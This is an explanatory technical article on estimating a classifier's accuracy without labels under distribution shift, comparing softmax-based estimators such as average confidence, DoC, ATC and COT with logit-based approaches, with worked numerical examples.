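# Softmax confidence and raw logits for estimating accuracy under distribution shift

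## Estimating accuracy when there are no labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. Developers measure accuracy by comparing the predictions with labels, the correct answers that people or later events supply. Once a classifier is in use, labels often come late or never, and the new data may no longer resemble the training data. Label-free accuracy estimation is the attempt to work out the classifier's accuracy on the new data without labels, mostly from the numbers it outputs.

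Labels are often late or hard to get. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a reversed charge, and a loan default only months after lending the money (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). Radar operators need manual checking or a second source to confirm that an echo came from a real target (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*). Engineers can instead use statistical tests to detect changes in the inputs, but the size of a change is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. For example, Leest and colleagues note that a failed database join that blanks a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a short delay in refreshing one other column may do a lot.

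### From an input to a confidence

For example, a classifier might label photographs as cat, dog or horse. Most of the network is an encoder, which turns a photograph into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises it. Real representations have hundreds of numbers, but in this example the photograph's representation has only two, 2 and 1.

The last layer is linear. For each class it holds one weight per number in the representation, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products (plus a constant, here zero). With weights of 1 and 0 for cat, 0 and 1 for dog, and 1 and −2 for horse, the sums are:

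- cat: 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2
- dog: 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1
- horse: 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0

These three sums are the logits, the raw scores the classifier gives the classes. A logit can be any number, negative ones included, and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For logits *z*, the probability of class *k* is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

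In the example, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for horse. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, cat. Cat also has the largest logit, since softmax never changes the order of the classes. The confidence is the largest probability, 0.665.

The simplest way to estimate accuracy is to average the model's confidence over all the new inputs, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. If three photographs have confidences of 0.665, 0.835 and 0.900, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

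### The task

Source data are like the data the classifier was trained on, and target data are the shifted data it is used on. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) sets up the problem in the form most later work follows. The estimator is given the classifier, labelled source data held out from training, and unlabelled target inputs, and it must estimate the classifier's overall accuracy on the target data as a single figure. It does not have to improve the classifier or identify which individual predictions are wrong, although some estimators do the latter in the process. Garg and colleagues rule out labelling a sample of the target data because of the cost and time involved, especially when the target data keep changing.

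*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) is stricter and assumes no access to the training data. It keeps the standard condition that source and target share the same classes, so every test example belongs to a class the classifier can predict.

To test an estimator, researchers withhold the labels of a labeled target dataset, then compare the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) sorts the public datasets used for this purpose into five kinds of shift.

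The most artificial kind of shift is corruption. CIFAR-10C takes the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, and degrades them in 19 ways, including blur and changed brightness, each at five severities. Collecting the data again produces a gentler shift. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs for the classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, gathered a decade after the original. In a subpopulation shift, the classes stay the same but the mix of cases within them changes. In Waterbirds, for example, the task is to classify birds as water birds or land birds, and the share shown against an unexpected background differs between training and test. A change of domain is a larger shift. In Office-31, a classifier trained on shop pictures is tested on photographs of the same kinds of office object taken with a webcam or a better camera. Data can also shift over time. Liu and colleagues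 train networks to classify research papers in a citation network on papers from before 2011, then test them on papers from 2015 to 2020.

Deployed systems seldom meet one of these alone. A hospital that borrows another hospital's model probably gets different scanners and different patients together.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

Averaging a classifier's confidences gives the right accuracy if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its accuracy matches its confidence at every level of confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

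Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of miscalibration. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins. The signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy over all predictions, shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. It matters more for accuracy estimation because it equals the error from using average confidence to estimate accuracy. This gap can be zero even when ECE is not. Suppose half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 70% of the time. The ECE is 0.10, but average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

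Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident, unlike a small older network, and they popularised a simple fix called temperature scaling. It divides every logit by one positive number *T*, the temperature, before softmax. With *T* = 2, the example's logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.665 to 0.506. With *T* = 0.5, it rises to 0.867. The scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. One chooses the *T* that makes the correct labels of the validation set most probable, which is the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood.

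Temperature scaling assumes that validation and test data come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues state, and distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose a model predicts "cat" for photographs with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and is correct two times in three on the source data. Its confidence of 0.665 is then about right. If blurred target photographs produce the same logits but are cats only half the time, the confidence is still 0.665, because softmax with a fixed *T* depends only on the logits. Collecting more labelled source data would not help. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) makes this point for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, explaining that a correction fitted on source data is optimal for source conditions and that source labels, however many there are, carry no information about target conditions.

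*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly average confidence can misestimate accuracy on satellite and aerial images. The study trained a linear last layer on each of 16 frozen encoders for four classification datasets, and fitted *T* on 400 clean images per dataset. On clean test images, average accuracy was 0.84 and ECE was below 0.04, so average confidence would have estimated accuracy well. Synthetic clouds at the third of five severity levels reduced accuracy to 0.34. ECE was then 0.400 for encoders pretrained on images of the Earth and 0.241 for general-purpose ones. Temperature scaling did not help, giving 0.403 and 0.251. Almost every model was overconfident, so average confidence would have overstated accuracy by roughly 25 to 40 percentage points.

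Motion blur of the same severity did less damage. Accuracy was still 0.66, and 13 of the 16 encoders kept their ECE below 0.2. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that confidence may stay high when accuracy collapses because the last layer receives nearly the same input as before and so returns nearly the same logits. In support of this, the encoders whose representations changed least under corruption tended to be the most overconfident, but this is a correlation across 15 encoders, with at least one clear exception.

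Temperatures fitted on source data also fail to transfer under real shifts. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one dataset and applied them to another, for two conditions each. The fitted temperatures were all below 1, meaning that the networks were underconfident on the small source validation set of 202 images. The most important result here is that temperature scaling barely changed the ECE on the new data and did not consistently improve it. Confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four cases, for instance from 0.721 to 0.764, but this is expected because a temperature below 1 raises confidence on every prediction, right or wrong.

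Average confidence can still be useful for estimating accuracy. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, average confidence with temperature scaling missed the true accuracy by less than one percentage point on Waterbirds, but by almost 39 on Office-31. Users can't tell from the confidences alone whether the error is small or large. More elaborate estimators, such as Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) and Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), also use the softmax probabilities but don't simply average them.

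### Two ways of judging an estimator

Researchers score estimators in two ways, which can give completely different results. One is mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. For example, an estimate of 80% has an error of 6 points if the true accuracy is 74%.

The other way is to check whether the estimate rises and falls with the true accuracy across many target sets. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, while Spearman's rank correlation measures only how well they agree on the order of the target sets. Both range from −1 to 1. Xie and colleagues use R-squared to measure how well the best-fitting straight line matches the points, on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues use R-squared for a stricter measure, which is how well the points fit the line where the estimate equals the true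 accuracy. Their version compares the squared errors with the spread of the true accuracies around their mean. It has no lower limit, and it is negative when the estimates do worse than using that mean for every target set. R-squared values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

Verdicts on accuracy estimators can differ widely. In a hypothetical example with four target sets, one estimator's figures are scattered but close to the true accuracy, while the other's are always exactly 20 points too high.

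| | True accuracy (%) | Scattered estimates (%) | Offset estimates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 76 | 72 | 96 |
| Set 2 | 74 | 74 | 94 |
| Set 3 | 72 | 71 | 92 |
| Set 4 | 70 | 73 | 90 |
| MAE (points) | | 2 | 20 |
| Correlation (Pearson and Spearman) | | 0 | 1 |
| R-squared, best-fitting line | | 0 | 1 |
| R-squared, estimate equals truth | | −0.3 | −79 |

The scattered estimates are ten times better than the offset ones by MAE, but they are worthless by correlation, while the offset ones are perfect. Deciding whether a model's accuracy is still above 70% requires a low MAE. But someone who can afford to investigate only three of twenty hospitals can use the offset estimates, because they rank the hospitals correctly.

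MAE and correlation can also disagree on real data. Liu and colleagues tested four network designs on the citation network. For one of them, GIN, they report that average confidence had an MAE of 30.09 points and a Pearson correlation of 0.85, while their own estimator, ALSA, which uses the logits, had an MAE of 2.14 points and a correlation of only 0.46. On the other three designs, ALSA did well by both measures, with errors of about one point and correlations of at least 0.97.

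A score that correlates highly with accuracy must still be converted into an accuracy estimate. MaNo, the score that Xie and colleagues compute, lies between 0 and 1 but is not itself an accuracy. To convert it, they fit a straight line relating the score to accuracy on corrupted images with known labels, then apply that line to images with other corruptions. Garg and colleagues object to this general approach because it needs several labelled target sets and because the line for one kind of shift may not hold for another.

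Liu and colleagues argue that estimators should use logits directly because softmax discards differences in logit size that an accuracy estimate needs. Garg and colleagues, who use softmax probabilities, point instead to a limit that applies to any score, which is that the estimate depends on assumptions about how the target data differ from the source.

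## How softmax-based estimators work

Softmax-based estimators all start from the classifier's softmax probabilities for every target input. With *n* inputs and *k* classes, these probabilities form an *n* × *k* matrix in which each row sums to one. The estimators differ in how much of this matrix they use and in what they take from the validation set, the labelled source data held back from training.

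An invented example illustrates the differences. A classifier labels photographs as cat or dog. The validation set has five photographs of each animal, and the target set has ten photographs without labels.

| | Confidence, highest first |
|---|---|
| Validation | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.82, 0.73 (wrong), 0.71, 0.55 (wrong) |
| Target | 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.82, 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.55, 0.52 |

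Accuracy on the validation set is 80%, and average confidence is 85%. On the target set, the classifier predicts "dog" for the photographs with confidences of 0.93 and 0.52, and "cat" for the other eight.

### Average confidence and difference of confidences

In the matrix, average confidence is the mean of each row's largest probability:

estimated accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₖ *p*ₖ(*x*ᵢ)

For the ten target photographs, this gives an estimated accuracy of 77%. The estimate relies on the classifier being calibrated, which is doubtful because it is already overconfident by 5 points on the validation set.

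Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a correction, the difference of confidences (DoC). It starts from the validation accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence between the validation set and the target set:

estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (validation confidence − target confidence)

In the example, this is 80 − (85 − 77) = 72%. DoC takes the average confidence on the target data and subtracts the 8 points of overconfidence found on the validation data. The estimate is correct if the classifier is equally overconfident on both. DoC would have failed on Lehmann and colleagues' cloudy satellite images because their classifiers were well calibrated on clean images, so there was almost no overconfidence to subtract.

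Guillory and colleagues also used DoC to measure how far the data had shifted. They fitted a linear regression to predict the loss of accuracy from DoC, using artificially corrupted images with known labels, then applied it to natural shifts, such as sketches of the ImageNet classes. This cut the prediction error by nearly half compared with other approaches. Standard measures of the distance between two data sets did not predict accuracy reliably on the natural shifts.

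After temperature scaling, DoC gives nearly the same estimate as average confidence, because the scaling already brings average confidence close to accuracy on the validation set. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) applied temperature scaling before every method, and the errors of average confidence and DoC differed by less than one percentage point in 13 of 17 comparisons.

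### Reweighting the validation errors

Another approach ignores what the confidences claim and looks up how often the classifier was wrong at each level of confidence. One divides the confidence scale into intervals, measures the error rate on the validation set in each interval, and averages these error rates according to where the target inputs fall:

estimated error = Σ_b (share of target inputs in interval *b*) × (validation error rate in interval *b*)

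In an example with two intervals, below and above 0.75, the lower interval contains three validation photographs, two of them misclassified, and the upper contains seven, all correctly classified. Half the target photographs fall in each interval, so the estimated error is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0 = 33%, and the estimated accuracy is 67%. Zang and colleagues express the same calculation as a weight on each validation error. An error in the lower interval has a weight of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, because that interval contains half the target photographs but only three tenths of the validation photographs.

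The idea comes from *Mandoline* (2021), a method in which users write "slicing functions" that group the data by properties they think are relevant to the shift, such as metadata. Garg and colleagues grouped the data only by confidence to get a baseline that needs no knowledge of the shift. The baseline's estimate is right if the error rate within each interval is the same on the target data as on the validation data.

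The estimate also depends on the choice of intervals. Garg and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 50 intervals, with either equal widths or equal numbers of inputs, and found that 10 of equal width worked best overall. In the cat and dog example, however, intervals of width 0.1 would fail because three target photographs have confidences between 0.6 and 0.7, and no validation photographs fall in that range to calculate an error rate from.

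### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), replaces the average with a count. It has two steps:

1. On the validation set, choose a threshold *t* so that the share of inputs scoring above *t* equals the accuracy.
2. On the target set, report the share of inputs scoring above *t* as the estimated accuracy.

With confidence as the score, eight of the ten validation photographs score above a threshold of 0.72, which matches the validation accuracy of 80%. Only five target photographs score above 0.72, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. Average confidence gave 77% from the same scores. Most of the gap comes from the three photographs with confidences of 0.67 to 0.69, which add about two correct predictions to the average-confidence estimate but none to ATC's count.

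The threshold does not separate right predictions from wrong ones, even on the validation set. The photograph at 0.73 is above it but misclassified, and the one at 0.71 is below it but correctly classified, so the two mistakes cancel out. Garg and colleagues expect ATC to work on target data if the two kinds of mistake still balance there. Suppose instead that the classifier is right about all five target photographs above the threshold and three of the five below it. The true accuracy is then 80%, but ATC estimates 50%.

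Besides confidence, Garg and colleagues used negative entropy as a score:

*s*(*x*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ(*x*) log *p*ₖ(*x*)

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has an equal share. With three or more classes, confidence and entropy can rank outputs differently. For example, (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) has higher confidence than (0.50, 0.50, 0), but the latter has lower entropy, 0.69 against 1.00, because it gives one class zero probability.

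With two classes, the confidence determines the other probability, so both scores put the inputs in the same order. ATC depends only on this order and on where the threshold falls in it, so the two estimates are identical. Temperature scaling also preserves the order with two classes and so has no effect on ATC, but with more classes it can reorder the inputs and change the estimate.

### Confidence Optimal Transport

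None of the methods so far accounts for which classes the classifier predicts. In the example, it predicts "cat" for eight of the ten target photos, although only half the source photos show cats. If half the target photos also show cats, at least three of the eight "cat" predictions are wrong. Accuracy is then at most 70%, so the estimates from average confidence (77%) and DoC (72%) are both too high.

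Lu and colleagues built Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) around this kind of mismatch, which they call pseudo-label shift. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. COT takes one label for each target input, in the proportions of the source data, and assigns the labels to the inputs as cheaply as possible. The cost of giving an input a label is the largest difference between its softmax output and a vector with 1 for that label and 0 elsewhere. This always equals one minus the probability of the assigned class, so the formula is

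estimated error = min over assignments *a* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1 − *p*ₐ₍ᵢ₎(*x*ᵢ))

where *a*(*i*) is the label assigned to input *i*.

In the example, the target set has five cat labels and five dog labels. The two photographs predicted as dogs take dog labels, and so must three of the eight predicted as cats. Choosing the three with the lowest confidence, at 0.55, 0.67 and 0.68, minimises the total transport cost. Their individual costs rise from 0.45, 0.33 and 0.32 with cat labels to 0.55, 0.67 and 0.68 with dog labels. This raises the average cost over all ten photographs from 0.23 to 0.31, so COT estimates an accuracy of 69%.

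The lower figure, 0.23, is the error that average confidence implies. Lu and colleagues proved that COT never estimates a lower error than average confidence does. Average confidence is the same transport calculation without the constraint on label proportions, so every input can take its own predicted label, which gives the lowest possible error estimate. They also proved that, if the label proportions are unchanged, COT's estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift. Average confidence has no such lower bound, so its estimated error can be close to zero even when most predictions are wrong.

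COT's weakness is its assumption about the labels. If the target set really contains eight cats and two dogs, all ten predictions could be right, but COT would still estimate an error of 31%.

Lu and colleagues also proposed a thresholded version, COTT, because a few very large transport costs can dominate the average. Its thresholding step comes from ATC. The threshold is set so that the share of validation inputs with transport costs at or above it equals the validation error. The estimated error is then the share of target inputs at or above the same threshold. COTT was more accurate than COT on most of their data sets, but it overestimated the error on a data set of online comments classified as toxic or not. They attribute this to a change in the label proportions.

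### The nuclear norm

Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, also used the spread of predictions over classes, but without assigning labels. They noticed that classifiers tend to put most inputs into a few classes when the data shift. For four ImageNet classifiers tested on corrupted images, the evenness of this spread alone had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy.

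To combine evenness with confidence, they treat the whole softmax matrix *P* as a mathematical object and compute its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix extends in each of several perpendicular directions. If all the rows are alike, only one singular value is above zero. If the rows point confidently to many different classes, many are large. Dividing by the largest possible value gives a score of at most 1:

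score = ‖*P*‖∗ / √(min(*n*, *k*) × *n*)

Four photographs and two classes are enough to show how this differs from average confidence.

| Softmax outputs | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain cats, two certain dogs | 1 | 1 |
| Four certain cats | 1 | 0.71 |
| Four photographs at 0.5 cat, 0.5 dog | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The nuclear norm score for the ten target photographs in the running example is 0.78. As with MaNo, turning this score into an accuracy requires a regression on labelled data sets, so 0.78 is not itself an estimate that 78% of the predictions are correct.

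A high score suggests high accuracy only if the target classes are fairly balanced. Deng and colleagues tested this by making some classes rarer than others. The score remained reliable when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most frequent one. At a ratio of 0.2 or below, the score became unreliable and ATC was more stable. Confident mistakes spread over many classes also produce a high score. Deng and colleagues think this is why their regression line fits poorly on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

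Some versions of COT also assume balanced classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares the softmax outputs with equal shares of every class, whereas Lu and colleagues use the label proportions of the source data. The two versions are therefore different estimators when the source data set is unbalanced.

### How much of the softmax output each method keeps

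| Method | What it keeps of the target softmax outputs | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | One average | 77% |
| DoC | One average | 72% |
| Reweighting | The distribution of confidences over intervals | 67% |
| ATC, maximum confidence | One count | 50% |
| ATC, negative entropy | One count, of a score that uses every probability in a row | 50% |
| COT | Every row of the matrix, matched to assumed labels | 69% |
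| Nuclear norm | The full matrix, reduced to one score | 0.78 (not an accuracy) |

Liu and colleagues criticize average confidence, ATC and COT for relying on softmax. But the example's estimates range from 50% to 77% even though they all use the same probabilities, so softmax cannot explain the differences between them. Average confidence discards far more information than softmax does, because it reduces a million probabilities (ten thousand inputs with a hundred classes each) to a single number.

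An estimator that uses logits may beat average confidence because it uses more than one number per input or fits more parameters to the validation set, so the improvement does not show that softmax removed useful information. Comparing against COT is a harder test because COT uses the whole softmax output, although it adds an assumption about the labels. The cleanest comparison would run the same flexible estimator once on the logits and once on the full softmax vectors.

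### Current use and the radar study

These methods date from 2023 or earlier but are still in use. Li and colleagues build temperature scaling, DoC and ATC into MOVAL, a tool for checking medical-image models, and fit separate parameters for each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, includes reweighting, average confidence, DoC, ATC and COT as baselines for a method that uses a second, general-purpose model.

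The November 2026 radar study by Zang and colleagues is a good test of what happens when the mix of predicted classes shifts. A radar detector has to tell the echo of a target, such as a ship or buoy, from clutter, which is echoes from waves. Clutter changes with the weather, so a detector trained in one sea may start to mistake one kind of echo for the other.

Suppose a fifth of the echoes come from targets, and the detector labels all of 100 new echoes as clutter with a confidence of 0.99. Its true accuracy is 80%. Average confidence estimates 99%. COT has to assign target labels to twenty of the echoes, counts each as 0.99 of an error, and estimates about 79%.

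Zang and colleagues used 71 groups of recordings made off the Chinese coast over three days, in seas of differing roughness. They trained eight detectors, each on one group, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70 groups. Estimates based on average confidence were generally less accurate the more the mix of predicted classes differed from the true mix. They were fairly accurate when the two mixes were close, but they greatly overstated accuracy on many recordings where the detector had a high error rate.

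Their alternatives, POT and TPOT, use the same formulas as COT and COTT. To compare the methods, they grouped recordings by true error rate and weighted each group equally, so that rare but severe failures counted as much as common mild ones. The figures below are average errors in percentage points on this balanced measure, so they are not comparable with ordinary MAE.

| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
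|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.17 | 38.28 |
| Reweighting | 31.97 | 36.03 |
| DoC | 31.45 | 35.11 |
| ATC, maximum confidence | 27.09 | 31.82 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 27.09 | 31.41 |
| POT (same formula as COT) | 3.76 | 9.51 |
| TPOT (same formula as COTT) | 2.17 | 6.20 |

As expected, the two versions of ATC are identical with two classes and differ slightly with five. The gap between the transport methods and the other estimators is much larger. All seven estimators used softmax outputs, so the probabilities still held enough information for a good estimate, at least when combined with the right label proportions.

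Those proportions are an important advantage. Zang and colleagues assume that the share of each class changes little between training and use, and that changing clutter causes most of the loss of accuracy. If a fishing fleet came into view, the share of target echoes would rise, and POT could estimate a lower accuracy for a detector that correctly reported the ships than for one that missed them.

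## What softmax removes from the logits and what it keeps

The case for estimating accuracy from logits is an argument in three steps:

1. Softmax compresses the logits, so it discards information.
2. The discarded information helps to tell correct predictions from wrong ones.
3. Estimators should therefore use the logits.

Liu and colleagues argue that softmax causes a "loss of magnitude differences". Algebra shows that it removes exactly one number per input, but only data can show whether that number is useful. Softmax-based estimators lose more information in the steps after softmax than in softmax itself.

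### The number that softmax discards

Suppose we add the same constant *c* to every logit of an input. This multiplies every exponential by exp(*c*), and the factor cancels:

exp(*z*ₖ + *c*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ + *c*) = exp(*c*) exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*c*) Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)) = *p*ₖ

The logits (4, 1) and (10, 7) differ by a constant of 6, so softmax gives both the same probabilities, 0.953 and 0.047. It discards the average logit, which is 2.5 in the first case and 8.5 in the second.

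An exact softmax loses nothing else. Taking the logarithm of a probability gives

log *p*ₖ = *z*ₖ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The subtracted term is the same for every class, so it drops out when we compare two classes:

log *p*ⱼ − log *p*ₖ = *z*ⱼ − *z*ₖ

The photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0 had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are one apart, like the logits. Subtracting their average from each gives 1, 0 and −1, which are the logits minus their own average of 1.

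Papers on different subjects prove this standard result. *COSMO* (2026), which covers adapting a classifier to new data without its source data, shows that each set of probabilities comes from only one list of logits that averages zero. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives the same formula for recovering that list and adds that the correspondence is smooth in both directions.

Xie and colleagues reach the same conclusion by splitting softmax into two steps, exponentiating the logits and dividing by the total. Two lists of exponentiated logits give the same result after division only if one is a multiple of the other, which means the original logits differ only by a constant added to every logit. They conclude that the division preserves the network's information. They object to the exponential, which they think magnifies errors in the logits. Two of the main papers in favour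 of alternatives to softmax therefore criticise it for different reasons.

The loss looks larger when there are fewer classes. Softmax turns *k* logits into *k* probabilities that must sum to 1, so only *k* − 1 of them are free. It therefore removes one degree of freedom out of 1,000 for a classifier with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and one out of two for a classifier that separates water birds from land birds.

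The result also explains why temperature scaling can work from the probabilities alone, although it is usually defined as dividing the logits by *T*. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out that the outcome is exactly the same, even though softmax has no inverse. One raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and divides by the new total. With *T* = 2, the square roots of 0.953 and 0.047 are 0.976 and 0.218, and the confidence becomes 0.976 / (0.976 + 0.218) = 0.818. Halving the logits (4, 1) gives (2, 0.5), and halving (10, 7) gives (5, 3.5), both with a confidence of 0.818. Temperature scaling therefore cannot recover the common level at any *T*.

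### Softmax keeps the size of the gaps

"Magnitude" can mean the common level of the logits, which softmax removes, or the size of the gaps between them, which it keeps.

| Logits | Common level | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 2.5 | 3 | 0.953 |
| (10, 7) | 8.5 | 3 | 0.953 |
| (8, 2) | 5 | 6 | 0.998 |

Softmax keeps some differences of magnitude in the logits. Doubling the logits (4, 1) to (8, 2), for example, raises the confidence from 0.953 to 0.998. *COSMO* likewise notes that centring the logits by subtracting their common level keeps differences of scale, so a classifier with larger gaps between its logits still produces more concentrated probabilities.

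On a graph with one logit on each axis, softmax gives the same output for every point on a line parallel to the diagonal. It removes the position along the line, which is the logits' common level, and keeps the distance from the diagonal, which reflects the gap between them. The only magnitude softmax loses is therefore the common level. That loss is a reason to use logits only if the common level predicts errors better than chance once the gaps are known.

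### Saturation and rounding

Softmax preserves the gaps between logits, but large gaps are hard to tell apart from the confidence alone. As the gap between two logits grows, the confidence saturates, or approaches 1. A gap of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995 and a gap of 20 gives 0.999999998, a difference of less than 0.0001.

Because computers store numbers with limited precision, standard softmax implementations round the top probability to exactly 1 when the gap between the logits is large enough. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that, with two classes, this happens at a gap of about 5.5 in bf16 (a 16-bit format), 16.6 in the usual 32-bit format and 36.7 in 64-bit.

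| Gap | Top probability, exact | Top probability, 32-bit | Other probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 | 1 − 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

At gaps of both 20 and 40, the 32-bit confidence is 1, but the other probability is about 500 million times larger at a gap of 20 than at 40. 32-bit floating-point can represent this difference because its numbers are spaced far more closely near 0 than near 1. A 32-bit number can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but adding anything much below 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves it at 1. Anyone who keeps both probabilities can therefore recover the gap from their logarithms, until the small one becomes zero at a gap of about 88.

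With more than two classes, the limits apply to the margin between the top logit and the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the others. Many low logits can together reduce this margin. If each of 999 other logits is 20 below the top one, the margin is 20 − log 999 ≈ 13.1, and the 32-bit confidence stays below 1.

Barron and colleagues studied this rounding because it sets part of the learning signal to zero during training. Their fix avoids adding the small terms to 1, so it also gives an accurate logarithm of the top probability. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, standard code returns 0 for this logarithm, while theirs returns the true value, about −3 × 10⁻⁸.

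Rounding is common in practice. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that storing logits in 16 bits to save disk space made confidence worse at ranking predictions. The paper measures ranking by the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is guessing. The worst case was a vision transformer, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10.

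| Precision | Confidences rounded to 1 (%) | Ranking of correct above wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2 | 69.3 |
| 32-bit | 81.8 | 85.9 |
| 64-bit | 1.9 | 94.9 |

For an older, convolutional network on the same data, only 1.5% of confidences were rounded at 32 bits, and moving to 64 bits did not visibly change the ranking. The study recommends converting logits to 64 bits before softmax or applying temperature scaling first. Temperature scaling works because it shrinks the gaps between logits. For example, a temperature of 2 reduces a gap of 20 to 10.

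Rounding loses information, but it probably does little harm to estimates of overall accuracy. Average confidence changes by less than one part in a million when 0.999999998 becomes 1. Rounding would also have little effect on ATC. In every case the study tested, the share of confidences rounded to 1 was smaller than the accuracy (82% against 99% in the case above). A threshold fitted to that accuracy would have been below 1, so ATC would have counted all the rounded inputs as correct whether their gaps were 20 or 40. Rounding is mainly a problem for people who want to find individual errors among very confident predictions.

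### From probabilities to a single average

Deng and colleagues describe one line of work as estimating accuracy from summary statistics of the outputs, such as maximum confidence and entropy. These summaries discard much more information than softmax does.

The softmax outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same largest probability, but their logits differ. Here 0 stands for a probability too small to matter. In the first output, the top logit is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than the runner-up's, while in the second it is 1.10 higher than both others. If a shift in the data raised the runner-up's logit by 0.5, the first prediction would change and the second would not. Entropy separates these two outputs, at 0.67 and 0.95, but it is also a single number, so other distinct outputs can have the same entropy.

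This can make an accuracy estimate wrong. Suppose every prediction has a confidence of 0.6, but predictions of the first kind are right 50% of the time and those of the second kind 70%. If the validation set contains equal numbers of each, 60% of its predictions are right, and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. If 90% of the target inputs are of the first kind, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 = 52%, but any estimator that uses only confidences will still give 60%. An estimator that uses all the probabilities can detect the change in the mix and give 52%, provided that each kind of prediction is still right as often as before.

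Taking the maximum also discards which class the classifier predicted. With two classes, nothing else is lost, because the other probability is one minus the confidence. But the predicted class can matter a lot. The transport estimators in the radar study used it and did far better than average confidence, even with only two classes.

Averaging the confidences then removes their spread. Suppose every input in data set A has a confidence of 0.75, while in data set B half the inputs have a confidence of 1 and half have 0.5. Both average 0.75. If the classifier is calibrated, its accuracy is 75% on both. But suppose that on the validation set it is right 98% of the time at a confidence of 1, 60% at 0.75 and 50% at 0.5. If the same rates hold on A and B, its accuracy is 60% on A and 74% on B, although their average confidence is the same.

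The error comes from averaging raw confidences before correcting them. Averaging itself is not a mistake, since every accuracy estimator has to produce a single number. Reweighting by confidence averages the observed success rates instead and gives the right answer in both cases.

One can count how many free numbers remain after each step, here for a target set of 10,000 inputs.

| | 100 classes | 2 classes |
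|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Softmax probabilities | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Confidences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average confidence | 1 | 1 |

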